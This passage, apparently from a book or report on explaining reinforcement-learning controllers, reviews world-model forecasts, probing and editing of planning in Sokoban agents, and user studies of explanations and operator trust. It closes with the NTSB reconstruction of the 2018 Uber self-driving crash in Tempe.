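Forecasts can also come from a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Engineers start the model in the current state, let the policy choose an action, have the model predict the next state, and repeat to produce a predicted sequence called a rollout.

A rollout is only as accurate as the model that produces it. Suppose a model of the invented plant assumes that each chiller cools the water by 3 degrees, but wear has reduced this to 2. With water at 10 degrees, a load of 7 and two chillers running, the rollout predicts 11 degrees after an hour and 12 after two. The water actually reaches 13 and then 16. The error grows because each prediction starts from the previous one. BCOOLER's early networks hardly responded to the proposed action, so their forecasts would have looked almost the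 same whatever the controller did. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Look Back* that some environments are too complex for a world model to predict.

If the controller uses the model to choose its actions, a wrong rollout can still be a faithful explanation, because it shows the false forecast that led to the action. If the controller chooses without the model, the rollout is an outside prediction, and its mistakes may have nothing to do with the controller.

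In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested how well such information predicts behaviour. They trained four agents to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, plan by trying out moves in a world model. DRC has no world model but does several rounds of internal computation before each move, and earlier researchers had argued that it plans. IMPALA shows no sign of planning. A separate network then predicted each agent's next five moves, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right.

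The predictor was right about MuZero 40 percent of the time when it received only the current state and move. Accuracy rose to 87 percent when it also received the sequence of moves that MuZero had explored most often. The remaining errors arose partly because MuZero plans again at every step and can change course. Access to the internal activations of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately. When the researchers deliberately made the world models worse, the agents' plans were a more robust basis for predicting moves than rollouts of the policy in a faulty model.

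In another test, the predictor had to forecast whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen square within five moves, though the square had no effect on the reward. The activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't help at all, probably because the agents didn't need to represent the square to earn reward. An operator could run into the same difficulty, since something that matters to bystanders may be missing from a controller's internal state if the reward leaves it out.

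A forecast of what the chosen action will do may not satisfy an operator who expected a different action. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) added a reverse world model, which predicts how the situation would have had to differ for the agent to prefer the action the person expected. At the invented plant, it might show that the controller would have run two chillers if the water had been one degree warmer.

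### Looking for a plan inside the network

DRC's activations had slightly improved predictions of its moves, but Chung and colleagues couldn't tell whether that was because the activations contained a plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan directly. They define planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and letting the result influence what the agent does.

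Their agent, trained on 250 million moves, played on an 8-by-8 grid. The network has three layers, and each layer keeps 32 numbers in memory for every square, so the researchers looked for the plan one square at a time. For each square, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction it would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never.

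They trained linear probes to give these answers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the network's activations. Here, it computes a weighted sum of a square's 32 numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. It has only 160 weights, so it can't do much planning itself. As a further check, the researchers trained similar probes on the picture of the board, and these did far worse than the probes that read the agent's memory. Giving the memory probes the eight neighbouring squares as well made little difference, so most of the information about each square was in its own 32 numbers.

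When the researchers drew the answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, although some had gaps or mistakes. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a short route turned out to be blocked, the arrows often changed to a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the plan read from its memory became a better prediction of what it later did. During training, these plans appeared at about the same time as the agent became able to solve more puzzles when given extra time.

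The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans was weaker because it came mainly from selected examples in which a better route replaced a bad one.

### Changing the plan and watching the moves

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information the probe reads. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to alter activations as well as read them. In the invented plant's record, the load rose with the temperature, so a probe could read the load perfectly from the temperature alone, even though the controller's rule doesn't use the load.

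Bush and colleagues changed the plan in the agent's memory. Each answer has its own set of 32 probe weights, w, and the researchers added these to the 32 numbers for a square, g:

g′ = g + w

They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, in which the agent normally took the short one. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and those for the right direction at the start of the long route. A trial counted as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated it with weights from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. These are the average success rates over 200 puzzles of each kind:

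| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes sometimes worked too, and their results varied widely, so success in a single puzzle would prove little. The trained probes did much better overall, particularly in the third layer. The new route also appeared in the agent's memory after the change. This is much stronger evidence than a readable plan alone, because changing the plan changed the agent's behaviour as we would expect if the agent was following it.

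Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another DRC network trained on Sokoban and found a way to read its plan without probes. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 held parts of the plan. For example, a high number for a square in one channel means that a box on that square will move right. Erasing the stored contents of these 59 channels at each step cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 percent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels cut it by 41.3 percent.

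Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the probes had learned a "predictive, not causal representation", because they also gave weight to channels that merely tended to change along with the plan. In a test of whether an edit could change the agent's next move, editing the box channels worked 86.3 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for a probe. For the agent's own path, editing the channels worked 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent for a probe. These results show that a probe can be good enough to steer an agent and still give an imprecise account of how it works. They are compatible with the high success rates that Bush and colleagues reported, which came from a different network and specially designed puzzles.

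Taufeeque and colleagues also examined the network's weights and found how it builds and rejects routes. Some weights extend a route one square at a time, either forward from a box or backward from a target. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along the route and erase it, so another can replace it. This supports the claim that the agent evaluates its plans, for which the earlier evidence was mainly examples.

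The network's preferences also differed slightly from its reward. The agent lost 0.1 points per step in training, so shorter routes earned more reward. But the plan channels contain no measure of length. The agent usually chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. An investigator who had looked only at the reward would have expected the agent to compare lengths.

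### Plans in language models, and automated searches

Researchers have often found information in language models that looks like a plan but that the models may not use. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) probed three families of models at the end of a line of text and found information about the text to come in all three. Swapping activations at that point between different texts showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on this information. In one task in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), probes predicted which animal a model would name in its next sentence, with moderate success for some models, but the paper concludes that the models were probably not planning.

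A probe can also add structure that isn't in the model's activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained a decoder to read a whole route from a model's activations in a navigation task. The decoder had to produce all the steps at once, because producing them one by one would have let it guess later steps from earlier ones.

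Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether software can do this kind of investigation. They gave teams of language-model agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it planned, without giving them the 2025 results or web access. On average, the teams recovered 8.33 of the 11 findings that Du and Chung had taken from the original paper. They were better at finding readable information than at designing edits that changed behaviour, and they didn't discover the network's search from both ends. The language models might have seen the 2025 paper in training, but that probably doesn't explain the whole result, because other research systems built on the same models recovered only 6 to 19 percent of the findings.

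### The distance to an industrial controller

Sokoban makes it unusually easy to look for a plan because the whole board is visible, moves have no random effects, and the network keeps separate numbers for every square. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

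Internal plans are much harder to find in a building's controller. The controller in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can't observe the building's full thermal state, so it infers the rest from a memory of past readings. It makes small changes to the thermostat setting, and a conventional PID controller operates the heating equipment. Its memory might contain a plan, but engineers have no grid of squares to guide their search for it.

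Engineers who wanted to read a controller's plans from its activations would first have to choose something to look for, such as whether it is about to cool the building before electricity becomes expensive. They could then train a probe on activations from past runs and compare it with one trained only on the sensor readings and forecasts, since a price forecast alone may be enough to predict early cooling. Finally, they would have to change the activations and check whether the controller's behaviour changed as expected. They could safely do this only in a simulator, so the result would depend on how accurate the simulator was.

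Some industrial controllers make no long plan for an investigator to examine. BCOOLER, for example, predicts only 15 minutes ahead and doesn't work out a sequence of later actions, but its predictions of energy use and sensor readings show its tradeoffs and expected results. If engineers save these predictions with each decision, an investigator can later compare them with what happened in the plant.

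## Experiments on whether explanations improve trust and judgement

Reward charts, saliency maps and saved forecasts are useful only if they help people judge a controller better. Researchers have tested this mainly on students and paid online workers. Participants typically watch a simulated agent, with or without an explanation, and then answer questions about the agent or decide whether to rely on it.

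### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Questionnaires measure reported trust, which is how much people say they trust a system. To measure calibrated trust, researchers have to let people choose when to rely on the system, then check whether it performs well at those times. They can also ask people to predict the system's next action or find its faults.

A person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. An operator at the invented cooling plant who knows that the second chiller starts at 10 degrees can predict every action the controller takes, but may not notice that 10 degrees is too late for a run of hot hours. Another operator may notice that the water keeps overheating but be unable to predict what the controller will do next. Either could give the controller a high trust rating.

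A higher rating is therefore not an improvement in itself. If a controller handles mild days well and hot days badly, a good explanation should make the operator more willing to leave it alone on mild days and quicker to take over on hot ones, even though the operator's overall rating might not change.

### Clips of the moments that matter

Watching a controller for hours is a slow way to get to know it, because most of what it does is routine. A policy summary is a short selection of situations that shows how the controller behaves. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose the situations by how much the agent's decision matters:

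I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Importance is the gap between the best and worst action values, which VIPER also used as a weight when training decision trees. In the reward example for the invented plant, running one chiller had a value of −12 and running two had a value of −18, so the importance of that hour is 6.

In the experiments, the program monitored an agent over 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept a summary of five moments, replacing the least important one whenever a new moment scored higher for importance. Each moment became a clip of 40 game steps, including the ten after the moment, and the program skipped the next 50 steps so that clips wouldn't overlap. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one if the new moment is more important. This keeps the summary from filling up with near-identical moments.

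Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty online workers watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play for them. They earned 10 cents each time they picked the better agent. For comparison, they also judged agents from random clips and from clips of the first moments of play.

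The odds of a correct choice were 2.38 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and about 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. If half of the choices were correct with random clips, for example, about 70 percent would be correct with HIGHLIGHTS. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on and participants expected it to get caught.

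In a second experiment with 48 workers, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents. Workers often mentioned a clip in which ghosts caught the weakest agent. They again chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people don't know what a short summary has left out, so they can feel equally sure of a good judgement and a bad one.

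HIGHLIGHTS has the same weakness as VIPER's weights because it relies on the agent's own action values. If the agent wrongly assigns similar values to the options in a dangerous situation, the summary will probably leave that situation out. Amir and Amir propose combining the importance scores of several agents to reduce this problem.

People also have to work out from the clips what the agent would do elsewhere. They might expect it to repeat what it did in similar situations, or they might guess its goals and work out which action serves them. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) simulated both kinds of reader and made summaries for each, and also asked people to predict the agent's actions in situations the summary had not shown. In a grid world, the simulated readers got 78 and 100 percent of nine test actions right from summaries made for them,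 but only 11 and 22 percent from summaries made for the other kind. A summary that helps one operator could therefore mislead another who reads it differently.

Later studies compared HIGHLIGHTS with other explanations or combined the two. *From Actions to Words* (2025) compared written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips by asking participants which of three videos showed the summarised agent. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* added charts of the separate reward values to the moments HIGHLIGHTS selected and asked participants which of two goals an agent prioritised. These tasks test whether people can recognise an agent or its priorities, but not whether they know when to rely on it.

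### Reward charts and saliency maps in a strategy game

Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University compared reward charts with saliency maps in a small strategy game built for the experiment. At each turn, the agent had to attack one of four objects on the map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost them for damaging friends. The 124 participants were mostly students, and none had studied computer science or taken a course in AI.

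Participants went through 14 of the agent's decisions. Each time, they predicted which object it would attack and then saw what it did. One group saw nothing more, while the other groups also saw a saliency map, charts of the expected reward of each type, or both. At the end, all participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

Only the group shown both reward charts and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than the group shown neither. Across all groups, people who saw reward charts did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012), while the evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

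The reward charts also showed that the agent often predicted large penalties for harming friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training it had sometimes attacked friends at random to explore, and its estimates still included the penalties for those attacks after the exploring had stopped. Eight of the 124 participants noticed this overestimate, and all eight had seen the reward charts. That is a small share, but it shows that some people without AI training can find an error in a controller's values if they can see the values separately.

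The explanations helped people much less with predicting the agent's decisions. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the session. When the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, every group did worse than random guessing. On three other decisions, people with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and people with none had the highest. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

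The people who described the agent best were therefore sometimes the worst at predicting its actions. Some people given explanations tried to account for everything they had seen, while those without explanations could use a simple rule, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand, so that people who need one can get it and others aren't overwhelmed.

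### After-action review

People given an explanation still have to work out what to look at and in what order. The US Army developed after-action review as a procedure for soldiers to discuss their decisions after an exercise. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, adapted it for assessing learned agents. In early studies, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues reported that participants found the procedure helped them organise their thoughts.

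Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, describe seven steps:

1. A facilitator explains the task and its rules.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. For each decision under review, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen.
4. The person assessing the agent describes what did happen.
5. The assessor explains why it happened.
6. The assessor writes down what the decision has taught them about the agent.
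7. After the last decision, the assessor draws lessons from all of them.

Khanna and colleagues tested the procedure with 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours and had no AI training. The participants watched an agent lose a simplified StarCraft II game, in which two players send troops down two lanes to destroy each other's bases. A diagram showed several moves the agent had evaluated, the replies and resulting situations it predicted, and its estimated chance of winning.

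The researchers distinguish a failure, a bad decision that people can see, from a fault, the bad reasoning behind it. Participants had to find faults in the diagrams for two decisions, which contained ten in total. The faults were based on errors the agent had made, though the researchers exaggerated some to make them easier to notice. In one, the agent predicted two troops of a certain type although the only building that produced them could make just one per round. In another, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent if it bought one soldier and 0.1 percent if it bought two.

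Both groups saw the same diagrams. Before seeing them, the review group had to say what the agent had done, why, and what they would change, while the comparison group only had to say what the agent had done. The review group also had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and could label the problems they found.

| Average per participant | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
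| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that matched one of the ten faults | 17.9% | 11.6% |

A larger share of the review group's reports was also correct, so people in that group weren't simply reporting more of everything. Since both groups had the same explanation, the improvement came from the procedure. The experiment can't show which part of the procedure mattered most, because it introduced the extra questions, the fixed order and the labels together.

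Even with the review, participants missed more than three quarters of the ten faults the researchers had listed, and most of the problems they reported weren't on that list. An engineer who followed up every report would have spent most of the time on false leads, unless some were real problems that the researchers hadn't listed. Participants also knew from the start that the agent would lose, so they were more like accident investigators than operators with no reason to expect trouble.

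### Finding the cause of a failure

Singh and colleagues tested the images from their reverse world model, which show what an agent would have needed to see to act as people expected. Seventy online workers watched a robot fail to make coffee in four scenes from a fictional kitchen. Each time, someone had moved, removed or blocked an object, and participants had to pick the object and what had happened to it from lists that allowed 16 combinations. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 also saw the generated images.

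People with the images found the cause 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 26.5 percent for people without them. They also reported a lower workload and took about the same time, around three and a half minutes per scene. The gap was widest in the scene where an object had moved, where 86 percent found the cause with the images and 33 percent without. When the missing object wasn't needed for the recipe, only 27 percent found the cause with the images, compared with 3 percent without.

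This is good evidence that a suitable explanation can help people find what triggered a failure. The scenes suited the method well because each had only one change and the images showed the kitchen roughly as the robot had learned to expect it. At the invented plant, an investigator would have to consider several changes at once, some of which might not be visible.

### Safe and unsafe agents

Explanations can describe one moment or the whole policy. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a study of 270 people. The explanations were of an agent that had to steer to a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker forced some harmful moves on it. In some scenarios, the agent had a safety mechanism that could replace a risky move.

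A local explanation gave the expected reward and estimated risk at particular moments. A global explanation was a diagram of the whole policy. It grouped similar situations and used arrows to show which actions led from one group to another. A combined explanation added the reward and risk estimates to the diagram and, where possible, showed whether each action served the task or safety. Participants said what the agent would do in a high-risk situation, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

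| Explanation | Correct answers, unsafe agents | Correct answers, safe agents |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Global | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Combined | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Adding local explanations to the global diagram made no difference for unsafe agents, where operators presumably need the most help. For safe agents, the gain was less than four percentage points. Each figure comes from 90 people answering three questions, so that gain is about ten answers out of 270 and could easily be due to chance.

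Participants also had to say which of two agents was safer, only one of which had a safety mechanism. For one of the three mechanisms tested, 40 percent chose correctly with local explanations, compared with 83 percent with the global diagram and 70 percent with both. Each of these groups had just 30 people. For the other two mechanisms, between 77 and 93 percent chose correctly whichever explanation they had.

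Shefin and colleagues separately checked how often the diagram gave the action the agent took, and found that it did so 63 percent of the time for the ordinary agent, 43 percent under attack, and 32 to 34 percent for the agents with safety mechanisms. Participants therefore did best on questions about the agents whose diagrams were least accurate. They had also watched videos of the agent failing and succeeding under attack, so they may have answered some questions from the videos.

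### Judging a plan when the explanation contains the answer

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 online workers to accept or reject plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Some plans came from a conventional search program that was always right. Others came from the language model GPT-4o, and the researchers made sure half of these were wrong.

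On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' trust in the search program averaged 5.68 when they first saw its plans and 6.27 after they learned that the plans were correct. For the language model without explanations, the figures were 3.97 and 3.85. Explaining why a plan was right or wrong didn't significantly change trust, but it raised the average number of correct judgements from 1.52 to 1.76 out of 2.

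However, the explanation also stated whether the plan was correct. People who received it knew the result when they decided whether to accept the plan, while the others had to decide before learning it. The improvement therefore mainly shows that people make better judgements once they know the answer. Operators rarely have an explanation that reliably tells them whether a plan is correct.

In another condition, participants could choose a step from which the language model would rewrite its plan. Trust averaged 4.45 with rewriting and 3.85 without it, while correct judgements fell from 1.52 to 1.38. Neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed a revised plan had been corrected and checked it less carefully. This would be over-reliance, but a study of 30 people is too small to establish it.

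### Deciding when to take over

An operator supervising a running controller needs to know which situations it handles badly. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) design summaries for this purpose in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*. They score a summary by training a simple model on its clips and testing how well that model predicts the agent's actions in other recorded runs. A search program tries many combinations of clips and keeps the best-scoring ones.

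The experiment used a simulated four-lane highway. The agent drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or only braked. Each of the 160 participants saw a five-run summary with either a high or a low score, then looked at pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair in which they would take control. Those who saw a high-scoring summary were more likely to pick the scene in which the agent was about to drive badly (p = 0.02).

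The experiment compared better summaries with worse ones, so it didn't measure how much people gain from having a summary at all. Participants also knew that they should take over in one of the two scenes. A real operator has to notice that something is wrong while the controller is running, and may have only seconds to act.

In a pilot study, people who saw a summary containing a collision tended to match it with other scenes of collisions, regardless of the agent's speed or how it changed lanes. One clip of a collision could therefore make an operator watch for crashes and overlook a more common fault.

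### Showing how an update changed the policy

People may assume that a new version of a controller is better than the old one. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this with 280 online workers. In each of five rounds, participants corrected an agent's moves in a grid world with coloured balls to collect and lava to avoid. A program then proposed a replacement policy that agreed with the corrections as closely as possible. The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent worse.

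One group learned only that the policy had been updated, and the new policy took effect automatically. About 65 percent of these updates improved the average score across 18 boards. The other groups saw the old and new policies side by side and could reject the new one. They saw this comparison on the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

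The choice of board mattered most when the update was harmful. People who saw the board with the largest difference correctly kept the old policy 72.7 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for people who saw the board they had corrected. The corrected board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board. It also gave people a clearer sense of how their feedback had changed the agent, which may have made a harmful update look like a success.

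At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a round for bonus money. Among those who had seen the largest differences, participants who let the agent play had better agents than those who didn't (p = 0.006). The other groups showed no such pattern. This choice comes much closer to measuring calibrated trust than a questionnaire does, because it could affect participants' bonuses and the researchers could check whether the agent deserved their trust. Overall satisfaction with the explanations was about the same in all three groups that saw demonstrations, so it didn't indicate which demonstrations led to better decisions.

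The program needed both policies' scores on every board to find the board with the largest difference. A plant owner whose simulator could produce such scores could compare the two averages instead. The demonstration would be more useful where the scores leave out something operators care about, because operators could look at the contrasting behaviour and judge it for themselves.

### Explanations that make a bad controller look good

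In the coffee experiment, people who saw the extra images reported significantly more trust than those who didn't. Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained those robots to be brittle, and participants had just watched them fail four times. An owner who measured only reported trust would count this as a success, although the added trust could lead an operator to rely on a robot that fails whenever someone moves a cup.

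Higher trust may still be reasonable if people who know why a robot failed rely on it only when that cause is absent. Some participants may also have been rating the helpful error reports instead of the robot, since one questionnaire item asked whether they were wary of "the tool". But the study can't show whether either reply is correct, because it didn't ask participants when they would let the robot work alone.

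Explanations can also reduce over-reliance, as the side-by-side demonstrations did for harmful updates. Those demonstrations worked because the program searched for the situation where the old and new policies differed most, even if the new policy looked bad there. HIGHLIGHTS lacks this safeguard because it selects situations using the agent's own value estimates. Owners who want an explanation to warn people about a controller's faults should therefore select what it shows using a separate source, such as a simulator or records of past failures.

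Unchanged trust is also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues suggest that explanations may have helped people adjust their trust to the language model's limits. To test this, they would have to check whether trust rose for correct plans and fell for wrong ones, since the two changes could cancel out in the average.

### From online workers to trained operators

None of these experiments tested cooling plant or control room staff. Solomon and colleagues warn that their results may differ in professional or high-stakes settings. Trained operators would probably be better at finding some faults, because they know what the equipment can do. Players who knew the rules could see that one building can't produce two troops in a round, and a plant engineer could just as easily spot the error in a forecast where a second chiller makes the water warmer.

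Errors were also far more common in the experiments than an operator would expect at work. Half of the language model's plans were wrong, and the coffee robots failed every time. Suppose a person given an explanation objects to 70 percent of bad decisions and 5 percent of good ones. About 93 percent of that person's objections are right if half of all decisions are bad, but only about 1 percent are right if one decision in a thousand is bad. An operator with the same skill would soon have good reason to stop objecting, and might then miss a real error.

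Over-reliance may also take months of good performance to develop, and none of these sessions lasted more than a few hours. But participants risked only small bonuses, while the grid operators Koster observed were responsible for their decisions and checked the software's results against other sources. It is therefore unclear whether operators would rely on a controller more or less than the participants did.

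Too much information is probably a problem for professional operators too. TenneT limited its operators to a fixed shortlist of strategies to avoid overloading them, which is much the same reason Anderson and colleagues recommend explanations on demand. After-action review has a longer record with professionals, though that record is for reviewing human decisions. Khanna and colleagues cite its use in medicine, transport and emergency response, and an analysis of 61 studies that found practical benefits.

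A plant owner could test an explanation in the operators' training simulator. Operators would work some shifts with the explanation and some without, and each shift would run normally except for a few faults planted at unannounced times. The owner could then count how often operators caught a fault, took over unnecessarily or left a failing controller running. A trust questionnaire at the end would show whether their confidence had changed along with their performance.

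## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and the records that allowed it to be traced

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Over-reliance on the automation, of a kind that short experiments can't reproduce, contributed to the crash.

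The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash in detail, because the car's software had saved its intermediate results as well as its final commands.

### How the software predicted Herzberg's path

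Uber had fitted a Volvo with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software dealt with each object around the car in five steps:

1. It detected the object and estimated its speed and direction.
2. It classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".
3. It gave the object a goal that suited its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally get the goal of continuing along that lane.
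4. It combined the goal with the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, to predict possible paths.
5. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, it changed the car's plan or tried to avoid a collision.

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it treated them as standing still. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians and measuring their speed, but it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

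| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
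| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Herzberg was crossing from the car's left to its right. Her positions over those seconds led towards the car's lane, but the software discarded the earlier positions each time it reclassified her. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to use a little of her history, it also used the goal assigned to that class, and so predicted that she would travel along the left lane, where there would have been no danger of a collision.

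At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her on the right. The plan would have made sense for an object standing still, but she was walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds it no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency.

### The delay and the limits on braking

The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber called this delay "action suppression" and had added it because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car made no sound to alert her when the delay began.

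Uber had also limited the car's braking to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. If braking within these limits could prevent a collision, the car would brake after the pause. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though harder braking could have made the impact less severe. The car responded in this second way 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

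The pause looks like the obvious mistake, but a rough calculation suggests that removing it would not have saved much speed on its own. Braking that built up at the permitted rate from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have taken off about

½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph

The car was travelling at 43 mph at that point, so it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. Stopping in time would have required either a correct prediction seconds earlier or much stronger braking. After the crash, Uber removed the pause, let the software brake even when braking would only soften an impact, and quadrupled the maximum rate at which braking could build up.

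### The operator

Video from inside the car shows that the operator was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked there 23 times. She looked down again 6 seconds before the crash and back at the road about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

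An attentive operator could probably have prevented the collision. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg about 243 feet ahead under street lighting. The car needed about 2 seconds to stop under full manual braking, which left the operator nearly 2 seconds to notice her and react.

The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Its cameras could have shown whether operators were watching the road, but supervisors rarely checked the videos.

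### Where the errors entered

The crash involved several of the six error origins. The NTSB describes what the parts of the software did but gives less detail about how Uber built them, so the last column is partly inference.

| Finding | Error origin | Learned or hand-written |
|---|---|---|
| The software kept changing Herzberg's class and never settled on pedestrian | Prediction | Probably learned, as such classifiers usually are |
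| It dropped earlier positions with each new class, and had no goal for people crossing away from a crosswalk | Prediction | Apparently rules that engineers wrote |
| It paused for a second, limited its braking, and did not brake hard just to soften an impact | Objective or constraints | Rules and limits that engineers wrote |
| Uber's design switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the software drove | Execution and supervision | A design choice |
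| The only operator was looking at her phone, and Uber rarely checked on its operators | Execution and supervision | Human conduct and company practice |

The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no sensor failures, so the error probably didn't originate in observation. The decision rule also seems to have worked sensibly on its input, since steering around a stationary object is reasonable. The record of the drive can't show whether the training data had too few people pushing bicycles.

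People at Uber knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and their training included motorised dummies that stepped into the road. The software nevertheless could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. A better classifier would have helped Herzberg. Keeping her earlier positions when the software reclassified her would also have helped, and would have required no further learning.

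The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing causes. Putting the operator first fits Uber's test design, which made her the main protection in an emergency. But an investigation that stopped at her failure would have left the software's faults in every other car in the fleet. The NTSB also cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, so the design relied on monitoring that was likely to fail.

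Simulations by Volvo and Uber suggest that Volvo's emergency braking or Uber's later software might have prevented the crash. Volvo tested its braking on 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors and that she walked straight at a steady pace. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and avoided the crash. Uber wrote that version after the crash, so the result is weaker evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar situation.

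### What the saved results added

The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to its log. In the forward video, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, but the NTSB found that the road was considerably brighter than it looks in the video. Without the intermediate results, the most natural explanation would have been that she appeared too late for anyone to react.

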